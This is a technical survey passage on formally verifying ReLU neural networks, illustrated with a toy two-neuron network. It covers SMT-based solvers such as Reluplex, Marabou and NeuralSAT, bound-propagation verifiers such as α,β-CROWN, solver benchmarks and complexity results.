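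But the solver can often rule out many combinations at once. Suppose it has decided only that neuron 1 is inactive. Then a1 = 0, so y = a2. Since z2 = x1 − x2 is at most 2, a2 is also at most 2, and y cannot reach 2.5. The solver can therefore rule out the last two rows of the table without deciding whether neuron 2 is active. In a network with 300 neurons, a contradiction after a single decision would rule out 2²⁹⁹ combinations.

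### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex divides the variables into free ones, which it can set directly, and dependent ones, whose values the equations determine from the free ones. It starts with every variable at 0 and then tries to bring each one within its limits. If a dependent variable is outside its limits, simplex looks for a free variable that can change in a direction that would help without leaving its own limits. It then rearranges an equation so that the two variables swap roles, a step called a pivot. If no such free variable exists, the constraints contradict each other.

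Reluplex adds a rule for ReLU neurons to the simplex method. It treats a neuron's input z and output a as separate variables and temporarily allows a to differ from max(0, z). It corrects this by changing z or a, which may push other variables outside their limits and require more simplex steps.

An easier query on the toy network, whether y can reach 1.5, shows how this works. One possible run is:

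| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y, and a1 with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | a1 does not match z1 |
| Raise z1, and x1 with it | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1 and raise x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | a2 does not match z2 |
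| Lower z2 to 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | None |

The last row is a solution, in which the inputs x1 = x2 = 0.75 give y = 1.5. Reluplex found it without splitting on either neuron.

For the original query, y ≥ 2.5, no series of repairs can succeed. Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron. When a neuron's count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits the query into one branch where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. On the toy network, the branch with neuron 1 inactive fails at once, as above. The other branch needs a second split, so the solver refutes three cases instead of four.

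Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. First, the solver computes tighter limits on the variables during the search. If the lower limit of z rises above 0, the neuron must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the limits settled all the others. Second, the solver looks for the cause of a contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the first five, it can undo the last three together.

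Reluplex also uses floating-point numbers, because a large query can take millions of pivots and exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that monitoring does not guarantee soundness.

### Solving times on ACAS Xu in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks. They ran eight simple queries about whether an output could reach a certain value, with a limit of four hours. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Yices solved two in under 40 seconds each, and MathSAT solved two, in 34 minutes and 2.7 hours. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that represents each phase as a whole-number variable, solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

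All eight answers were SAT, so the comparison did not test whether any of the solvers could prove a property. Part of Reluplex's advantage came from using floating-point arithmetic, while the SMT solvers used exact arithmetic.

The ten ACAS Xu properties were a harder test. These are averages for each network that Reluplex settled:

| Property | Networks settled | Time per network | Splits per network |
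|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved | 2.7 hours | 37,131 |
| 2 | 1 proved | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
| 2 | 35 violated | 39 minutes | 8,129 |
| 3 | 42 proved | 11 minutes | 1,240 |
| 4 | 42 proved | 5 minutes | 570 |
| 5 | 1 proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 proved | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 8 | 1 violated | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 proved | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 proved | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

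Together these runs took about ten days of computing, not counting the five queries that timed out. Even the half-million splits for property 6 are a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

The size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network. In a separate test of local robustness, Katz and colleagues proved that an ACAS Xu network gives the same advice everywhere near a certain point. The proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and 4 hours when it could change by up to 0.1. In a small region, most neurons can be in only one phase, so the solver has fewer neurons to split on.

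### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but version 2.0 uses an algorithm called DeepSoI by default, as Wu, Isac and colleagues describe in *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Reluplex repairs one neuron at a time, and each repair can disturb another neuron. DeepSoI instead adds up how far all the neurons are from satisfying the ReLU rule and tries to lower the total, partly through random moves. If the total reaches 0, Marabou has found a solution. Otherwise it splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

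Version 2.0 also reduces the computation needed for each split. Before the search begins, Marabou adds a variable t = a − z for each neuron, with t ≥ 0. It makes the neuron active by lowering the upper limit of t to 0, or inactive by lowering the upper limit of a to 0. Neither change adds an equation, so simplex need not rebuild its tables. According to Wu and colleagues, this more than halves the running time of the simplex engine. Marabou also recomputes the limits on the neurons layer by layer whenever the search reaches a new case.

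Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, using one processor core and a one-hour time limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its typical peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes, mainly because it no longer saves a full copy of the simplex tables at every split.

An advantage of the SMT approach is that users can add their own constraints to a query, since a query is a list of constraints. One group of researchers used Marabou to check whether a robot's navigation network could trap it in an endless loop. Their query contained a copy of the network for each time step, constraints describing the robot's motion, and a constraint that the last state equals the first. Marabou found loops where gradient-based methods had found none, and researchers later saw such loops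 on real robots.

Others still build on the original algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a verification framework for convolutional networks that is based on Reluplex.

### Learning from refuted cases

A solver that backtracks after a contradiction without recording its cause may reach the same contradiction again in another part of the search. SAT solvers have avoided this since the 1990s with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which stores the reason for each contradiction as a new constraint. Ehlers's verifier Planet learned such clauses for neural networks in 2017, but Marabou 2.0 still did not in 2024.

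NeuralSAT, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer introduced in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), makes clause learning central. It creates a true-or-false variable for each neuron. Let r1 mean "neuron 1 is active" and r2 mean "neuron 2 is active". On the toy query y ≥ 2.5, the method works like this:

1. With no phases decided, a1 and a2 can each be as large as 2, so simple limits only show that y is at most 4. The solver tries "not r1", making neuron 1 inactive.
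2. Now y is at most 2, which is a contradiction. The solver negates the refuted choice and learns the clause **r1**.
3. The clause forces neuron 1 to be active. The solver tries "not r2", which gives y = a1 ≤ 2, another contradiction. It learns the clause **r2**.
4. Both neurons must now be active, so y = 2·x1 ≤ 2. This is a contradiction too, and the solver has no decision left to undo, so the answer is UNSAT.

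In larger networks a contradiction usually involves several decisions. If the solver refutes the combination "r1 and not r5", it learns the clause "not r1, or r5". From then on, whenever r5 is false, it can conclude without any arithmetic that r1 is false.

Clauses can also combine to produce new ones. Duong and colleagues give an example with four clauses:

- not r1, or r2
- not r1, or r3, or r5
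- not r2, or r4
- not r3, or not r4

Suppose the solver made r5 false in its third decision and makes r1 true in its sixth. The first clause then forces r2 to be true, the third forces r4, and the second forces r3. But the fourth clause forbids r3 and r4 from both being true. Working backwards through these steps, the solver finds that r1 and "not r5" were enough to cause the conflict, and it learns "not r1, or r5". It returns to its third decision, discards the fourth and fifth decisions, which did not contribute to the conflict, and sets r1 to false.

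A clause that mentions c of a network's n neurons excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ combinations of phases. In the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, which had 62,464 neurons, the average clause mentioned 16. A clause of that length excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations, but it saves less time than this number suggests, because a solver without clauses would also have dismissed most of them in large groups.

Learned clauses also make restarting a search worthwhile. If NeuralSAT has explored 300 branches or run for 50 seconds without an answer, it discards its decisions, keeps its clauses and tries the neurons in a different order. On 60 difficult image-classification queries, restarts raised the number it solved from 38 to 58. NeuralSAT learned clauses both with and without restarts, so this experiment does not measure how much clause learning helps by itself.

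NeuralSAT outperforms Marabou on larger networks. It proved 137 of the ACAS Xu queries and refuted 47, almost the same as the 2021 version of Marabou, which proved 138 and refuted 46. On three sets of larger image networks, Marabou solved no queries, while NeuralSAT solved 95% as many as α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier at the time.

VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT, checks after each decision whether other neurons can still be in either phase. If a neuron can only be in one, the solver does not have to split on it. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, tested it on 51 hard queries about networks that read handwritten digits. NeuralSAT solved 4 of these within 15 minutes each. Adding only the new check raised this to 6, and adding only a parallel search raised it to 14. With both, VeriStable solved 38, and with restarts as well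 it solved 48. The two techniques work better together because the check leaves fewer branches, so the parallel search can cover more of them at once.

α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the same queries, but the comparison is tilted against it, since the researchers had built the benchmark by removing everything that α,β-CROWN or another rival could solve within 200 seconds. VeriStable also settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries.

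### Shorter clauses from proofs

A short clause excludes more combinations than a long one, so it helps to leave out decisions that did not contribute to a contradiction. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) does this by examining the proof of each contradiction. It connects Marabou, which does the arithmetic, to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, which manages the phases and clauses.

Suppose that on the toy network the solver first makes neuron 2 active and then makes neuron 1 inactive. If it simply recorded both decisions, it would learn "r1, or not r2", which excludes one of the four combinations. The proof of the contradiction, however, is:

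- y = a1 + a2
- a1 ≤ 0, because neuron 1 is inactive
- a2 ≤ 2, because z2 ≤ 2
- so y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5

The limit on a2 held before the solver made any decision, so only the decision about neuron 1 appears in the proof. Picid's method therefore gives the shorter clause "r1", which excludes two combinations. In a real query, a limit may depend on earlier deductions, and Picid traces each deduction back to the original constraints or a decision.

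Isac and colleagues tested Picid on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 90 minutes. They compared it with a version of Marabou that also records proofs. The average times cover only the queries that all three configurations solved:

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Average time to prove | Average time to refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, one core | 84 | 40 | 647 seconds | 465 seconds |
| Picid, one core | 98 | 41 | 256 seconds | 200 seconds |
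| Picid, 16 cores | 109 | 45 | 147 seconds | 81 seconds |

Across four benchmarks, Picid on one core was 2.5 to 6 times as fast as Marabou at proving properties. Its speed at finding counterexamples ranged from about half of Marabou's to four times Marabou's. One would expect this difference because clause learning mainly helps a solver exclude cases, and a proof has to exclude all of them, while a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds.

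These times are still long compared with those of the best tools in the 2025 competition, which needed at most about two minutes per query. In return for the extra time, users get a detailed certificate for each proof, and more than 99.9% of Picid's certificates were valid. General SMT solvers are still much slower. In preliminary tests by Isac and colleagues, cvc5, the successor to CVC4, solved no ACAS Xu query in two hours.

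### Reusing clauses in related queries

Engineers often ask many similar questions about one network. To find how far an image can change before its label does, for example, they may test one value of ε, then a larger or smaller one depending on the answer. Most verifiers start each query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows when a solver can safely keep the clauses it learned in one query for the next.

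A query is a pair (X, Y), where X is the input region and Y is the set of forbidden outputs. A second query about the same network refines the first if its X and Y both lie inside those of the first. Every clause learned from the first query then holds for the second, because if no input in the larger region produces a forbidden output with certain neurons in certain phases, no input in a smaller part of that region can do so either.

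On the toy network, the clause r1 remains valid if the input range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5, but it may fail if the range grows. With inputs from −2 to 2, the point x1 = 1.4, x2 = −1.5 makes neuron 1 inactive and gives y = 2.9, so a solver that kept the clause would exclude a real counterexample.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou and tried it on three tasks:

- **Largest safe change.** They searched for the largest safe ε around each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185. The gain is modest partly because a query can only use clauses from queries with a larger ε.
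- **Dividing the input region.** When a query timed out, they cut its region in half and passed its clauses to both halves. On 491 queries about the stability of a spacecraft-docking controller, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.
- **Explaining a classification.** They looked for a small set of pixels that is enough to fix a road-sign network's answer, whatever the other pixels are. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse, and for these the average set shrank only from 849 to 844 pixels.

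Reuse worked best in the second task, where every new query lies inside the one that produced it and can inherit all of that query's clauses. In the third task, the search often moves to a different group of pixels after a successful proof, and the new query then doesn't refine any earlier query on that path.

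## Bound propagation with branch and bound

α,β-CROWN won the yearly competition every year from 2021 to 2025, with a method that works quite differently from Reluplex. Instead of searching for a counterexample, it computes a guaranteed limit on the network's output, and it splits the query into cases only if that limit is too loose. For the toy network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between −1 and 1, it has to get the guaranteed limit on y down to 2.5 or less.

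### Intervals

Interval propagation is the cheapest way to get such limits. Suppose the values entering a layer lie between lower limits l and upper limits u. Let W⁺ be the layer's weights with the negative ones set to 0, and W⁻ the weights with the positive ones set to 0. The weighted sums z = Wx + b then lie between:

- W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- W⁺u + W⁻l + b

A ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which the next layer takes as input. In the toy network, z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, so the neurons' outputs a1 and a2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5.

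The limit is loose because intervals don't capture the connection between z1 and z2. z1 reaches 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, where z2 is 0. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate the problem by adding the same two sums. The total is 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2, but adding the two intervals gives −4 to 4. The excess grows quickly with depth. When they used intervals for some inner layers of digit classifiers, the limits on the scores loosened by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

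### Two lines for each neuron

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, keeps the connection to the inputs by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, only one phase is possible and the neuron is already linear. If l < 0 < u, its phase is undecided, and CROWN uses two lines:

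- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
- a ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and never rises above the graph. Zhang and colleagues set its slope α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the smallest area between the line and the graph. For curved functions such as the sigmoid, they use tangents and chords in the same way.

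To find an upper limit on the output, CROWN works backwards through the network:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each of those outputs with its upper line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative.
3. It replaces each z with the weighted sum of the layer before, and collects the terms.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left.

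The result is a linear formula in the inputs, and its largest value over a box is at a corner. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must first run the same procedure for every hidden neuron, treating each one as the output. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, which is far slower than exponential growth. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

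In the toy network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. This gives:

- y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound of 3 is tighter than 4 but still does not prove the property.

### Tuning the slopes

That calculation did not use the lower lines because both neurons have positive weights in y. A lower limit on y, whose true minimum is 0, does use them. Since u = |l|, the rule of Zhang and colleagues sets both slopes to 1, which gives y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≥ −2. Setting both slopes to 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact.

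α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, developed, searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. It calculates how the limit would change with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that helps, and repeats. This is how engineers train a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct limit, so α-CROWN can stop at any point without becoming unsound.

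Most complete verifiers of the time used linear programming to bound each case. They described an undecided neuron by three inequalities, a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the upper line, which form a triangle. If l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same limit as the linear program. But α-CROWN can also improve l and u for the hidden neurons as it adjusts the slopes, so it can give a tighter limit than the linear program. A linear program has to treat l and u as constants, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear.

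### Splitting into cases

If the limit is still too loose, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and bounds its two phases separately. This is branch and bound. On the toy network it goes as follows:

| Case | Limit on y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No phases decided | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | Split on neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| Neuron 1 active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Split on neuron 2 |
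| Both active | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | Proved |

The proof needs three cases, as it did with Reluplex.

The choice of neuron strongly affects the number of cases. BaBSR, a common rule, estimates how much each split would improve the limit and picks the best. Filtered smart branching takes the most promising candidates and computes the limits they would give. On one set of 100 image-classification queries, it cut the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

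A verifier can also split the range of an input. Cutting the range of the toy network's x1 at 0 and 0.5 gives three cases, with limits of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. Input splitting works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so verifiers usually split on neurons when the input is an image.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, save time by computing bounds for only some intermediate cases. They observed that a further split nearly always tightens the bound. Their tool therefore splits on several neurons at once, and if that proves the case, it searches backwards for the smallest number of splits that would have been enough. This cut the average time by 17 to 30% on 500 queries about handwritten digits and small photographs.

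### Adding the split constraints

Plain CROWN uses only part of the information from a split. When neuron 1 is active, CROWN replaces a1 with z1 but does not use the fact that z1 ≥ 0. On the toy network, this gives y ≥ z1 = x1 + x2 ≥ −2, a worse lower limit than the 0 that α-CROWN found before the split.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding a multiple of the constraint to the formula. Since z1 ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting βz1 for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the value, so the result is still a correct lower limit:

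- y ≥ z1 − βz1 = (1 − β)(x1 + x2)

With β = 1 the limit is 0 again. β-CROWN has one such multiplier for every split and tunes them together with the slopes.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. Suppose the network had a third neuron with z3 = x1 + x2 − 1. This neuron cannot be active while neuron 1 is inactive, but plain CROWN cannot detect the conflict. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain CROWN's limits can fail to reach an answer even after splitting on every neuron, so α-CROWN called a linear programming solver when it got stuck. With multipliers, the constraints z1 ≤ 0 and z3 ≥ 0 allow the verifier to add βz1 − βz3 to any lower limit. This expression equals β, which can be arbitrarily large, so the limit can rise indefinitely, which proves that the case contains no inputs. Wang and colleagues showed that β-CROWN with branch and bound is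 complete.

The method suits graphics processors because each limit comes from a series of matrix multiplications, much like those used to run or train the network. All the cases share the same weights and differ only in their phases, slopes and multipliers, so the processor can bound thousands of them at once. Linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel like this. On the 100 queries mentioned above, β-CROWN examined an average of 208,000 cases in 118 seconds, while an older verifier based on linear programming examined 1,000 in 2,368 seconds. β-CROWN therefore examined about 4,000 times as many cases per second, though the two ran on different hardware. However, the slopes take up a lot of memory, and the limits contain rounding errors.

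### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every counterexample must satisfy but that the lines for single neurons do not imply. Let p be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If the search has shown that no counterexample has neuron 1 active and neuron 5 inactive, the verifier can add p1 ≤ p5, which is the clause "not r1, or r5" from the previous section written as arithmetic. α,β-CROWN's BICCOS component derives such inequalities from cases it has already settled.

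Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) tested BICCOS in *Clip-and-Verify*. It raised the number of proofs from 20 to 25, out of at most 29, on a set of small image networks, but only from 119 to 121, out of at most 168, on larger CIFAR-100 networks. Adding their own method, also called Clip-and-Verify, raised these totals to 27 and 131. Clip-and-Verify has been part of α,β-CROWN since 2025.

Clip-and-Verify removes inputs that cannot be counterexamples. The first limit on the toy network was y ≤ x1 + 2, so the property already holds wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. The verifier can shrink the input region to x1 between 0.5 and 1. There, z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. The new limit is:

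- y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This proves the property without any splits. Zhou and colleagues call the step relaxed clipping because it always leaves a box, even if the remaining region has slanted edges.

Complete clipping keeps the slanted edges and uses them to tighten the limits on selected neurons directly. Suppose the remaining inputs satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0, and the verifier needs a lower limit on v·x + c, where v holds the coefficients. If the box has centre m and half-widths εⱼ, the best limit is the largest value, over all β ≥ 0, of:

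- (v + βg)·m − Σⱼ |vⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ + c + βh

β is the only unknown in this expression, which is piecewise linear with breakpoints where some vⱼ + βgⱼ is 0, so sorting the breakpoints is enough to find the maximum. If there are several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten iterations.

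Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of clipping on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability (LSNC) | 142 million | 66 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

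Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but each case took longer, and on NN4Sys it more than doubled the total time. It saves time on the hardest queries. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping could not prove stability within three days. With complete clipping it finished in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion cases.

### Zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming

A **zonotope** describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. In the toy network, x1 and x2 serve as the first two unknowns. Two parallel lines bound each undecided ReLU, and a new unknown gives the position between them, so a1 = z1/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3, and similarly for a2 with e4. Adding them gives y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which lies between −1 and 3. CROWN's lines need not be parallel, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues on larger networks, this let it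 prove robustness to changes 19 to 26% larger than a method with parallel lines could. Kaulen and colleagues report that CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes.

**Star sets.** A star set also has a centre and shared unknowns, but it can include linear constraints on them. A verifier can therefore pass a star set through a ReLU exactly, by splitting it into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z ≤ 0. The toy network produces four star sets, and y is at most 2 in all of them. Exact calculation can double the number of sets at every neuron, so tools also use approximate versions. nnenum and NNV are based on star sets. If a property is false, NNV can compute the whole set of counterexamples instead of a single one.

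**Mixed-integer programming.** This method gives each undecided neuron a variable p that must be 0 or 1, and replaces the ReLU with four linear constraints:

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·p and a ≤ z − l(1 − p)

If p = 1, these force a = z, and if p = 0, they force a = 0. A general optimiser such as Gurobi can then solve the whole query exactly. It first lets p take fractional values, which gives the triangle again, so tight l and u help here too. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks, with limits from α-CROWN. On the 100 image queries above, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming failed to answer 68% within an hour, compared with 3% for β-CROWN.

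### The convex relaxation barrier

Tuning the slopes cannot bring the toy network's limit below 3 without a split or some other additional information. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both z1 and z2 are 1, so the true value of y is 2. But the triangle allows a neuron with z = 1 to output anything from 1 to 1.5, and if both neurons output 1.5, y is 3. A method that considers each neuron separately, and knows only the range of its z, cannot exclude this point, because the triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over that range.

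Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that this barrier applies to a large family of verifiers, including CROWN. They then spent more than 22 CPU-years measuring how much it matters. For each network, they computed the tightest limits that any method in the family could give, and used these to estimate its robust error. This is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as they are or after some change of up to ε per pixel. An attack gives a lower limit on the robust error, and a verifier gives an upper limit. These are their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

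| Training | ε | Error on unchanged images | Robust error: found by attack | Upper limit: fast method | Upper limit: tightest in family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 75.85% | 65.70% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 71.34% | 61.59% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 18.32% | 17.24% |
| For verifiability | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 66.85% | 60.17% |

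For the first two networks, the tightest limits in the family were only about ten percentage points better than those of a fast method. They were also far above what the attack found. A weak attack could explain some of that gap, but the verifier could not determine whether it did.

Splitting gets past the barrier because each case has its own, smaller relaxation. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. CROWN proved that the classifier was robust on 16% of the images. PRIMA, which adds constraints on several neurons at once, proved it for 51%. β-CROWN with branch and bound, helped by mixed-integer programming for some hidden neurons, proved it for 70%. Attacks had shown that the classifier could be robust on at most 84%.

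*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that a verifier can also get past the barrier while treating neurons one at a time, if it considers each neuron's separate inputs and not just their sum z. On the toy network, x1 ≤ 1 implies a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives y ≤ 2. A neuron with many inputs has a vast number of such inequalities, so the verifier has to search for the useful ones.

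### Training a network to be verifiable

Engineers can also change the network instead of the verifier. Salman and colleagues tested a training method that minimises the verifier's upper bound on the worst loss near each example, not just the loss on the example itself. This favours weights for which the bounds are tight. At ε = 0.1, it reduced the tightest upper bound on the robust error from 61.59% to 17.24%. An exact mixed-integer solver also finished every query for this network within the one-hour limit, giving a robust error of 14.45%, but ran out of time on many queries for the other networks.

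Accuracy fell only modestly at first, with 4.09% of unchanged digits misclassified, compared with 3.33% for the network trained on adversarial examples and 2.05% for the ordinary one. The error rate then rose steeply with ε, to 15.72% at ε = 0.2 and 67.97% at ε = 0.4, although the limits at ε = 0.4 were very tight.

These figures come from small networks and a single training method, so they do not show today's trade-off. Salman and colleagues already pointed to a better result from training with interval propagation. Intervals give loose bounds on most networks, but a network trained with them can adapt so that the bounds become tight. The robot-navigation controllers in ARCH-COMP are a more recent example of how much time such training can save.

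## How large a network can be verified

In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 competition queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 125 of 200 queries about two classifiers with fewer than 77,000 parameters each. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle a network. Complexity theory establishes how hard the worst queries are, while competitions measure how verifiers perform in practice, usually within a few minutes per query.

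### Why the worst case is hard

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the right phase for each neuron, linear programming can quickly confirm a counterexample. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that it is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP, by translating 3-SAT into verification. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes every clause true.

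One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, consists of such translations. Kaulen and colleagues describe networks with one input for each of v variables, a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons for c clauses, and two outputs. The following construction has that shape:

- Each variable becomes an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- Each clause becomes a neuron that outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. For "p or q or not r" the neuron is ReLU(r − p − q).
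- The output y1 is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- For each variable, two more neurons compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The output y2 is the sum of these values.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. The condition on y2 is necessary because setting every input to ½ makes every clause neuron 0 for any formula.

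### Rounded arithmetic

These results treat a network's numbers as exact. Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning they compute with whole numbers of a few bits to save time and energy. A bit-exact query concerns the outputs the hardware produces, including rounding. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that such queries are PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it contains problems harder than any in NP.

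The hardness depends on very long numbers. A query can set a number's width to 1,000,000 bits using only seven digits. If a property only compares numbers bit by bit, the length adds little difficulty, because each position is independent. But the network's arithmetic links the positions. Doubling a number, for example, shifts every bit by one place. A short query can therefore describe a very long computation inside one number. If the width is fixed, for example at 8 bits, a counterexample is short and can be confirmed by running the network once, so the problem is in NP again.

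### Applying a network again and again

A controller runs many times in a row, and each run affects the next. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a simple version of this, in which a ReLU network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four new ones, which become its next input. No layer has more than four neurons. They considered whether any starting point in a given box ever reaches a given target region, and found that the difficulty depends on how the query limits the number of steps:

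- If the query writes the limit as a row of tally marks, so that a longer run needs a longer query, the problem is NP-complete.
- If it writes the limit in binary, where 20 digits are enough for a million steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, which is provably harder than anything in NP.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable. No program can answer every such query correctly, even with unlimited time.

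The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's tape, a string of 0s and 1s, as a number in base 4, with each 0 written as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape "01" becomes 0.13 in base 4, or 7/16. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 1/3 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 5/6 and 1. The gap between these ranges is necessary because a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so it could not be 0 on one range and 1 on the other if the ranges touched.

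However, most points in a box are not valid tapes, and an invalid tape might lead to the target region. Bournez and colleagues therefore use the fourth number as a flag, which rises above 0 as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never falls back.

Restricting networks to a few neurons per layer does not make verification easy in general. Verifying even a single run of a width-4 network is NP-complete if the network can be deep. Bournez and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, the computation required grows with the depth or the number of steps, not with the width.

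### What the worst case does not imply

A hardness theorem is about the hardest queries of a given size and does not show how common those are. In 2025 three tools settled all 100 SAT ReLU queries, which encode random formulas with up to 100 variables. They also settled nearly all of the ACAS Xu queries, even though each ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of phases.

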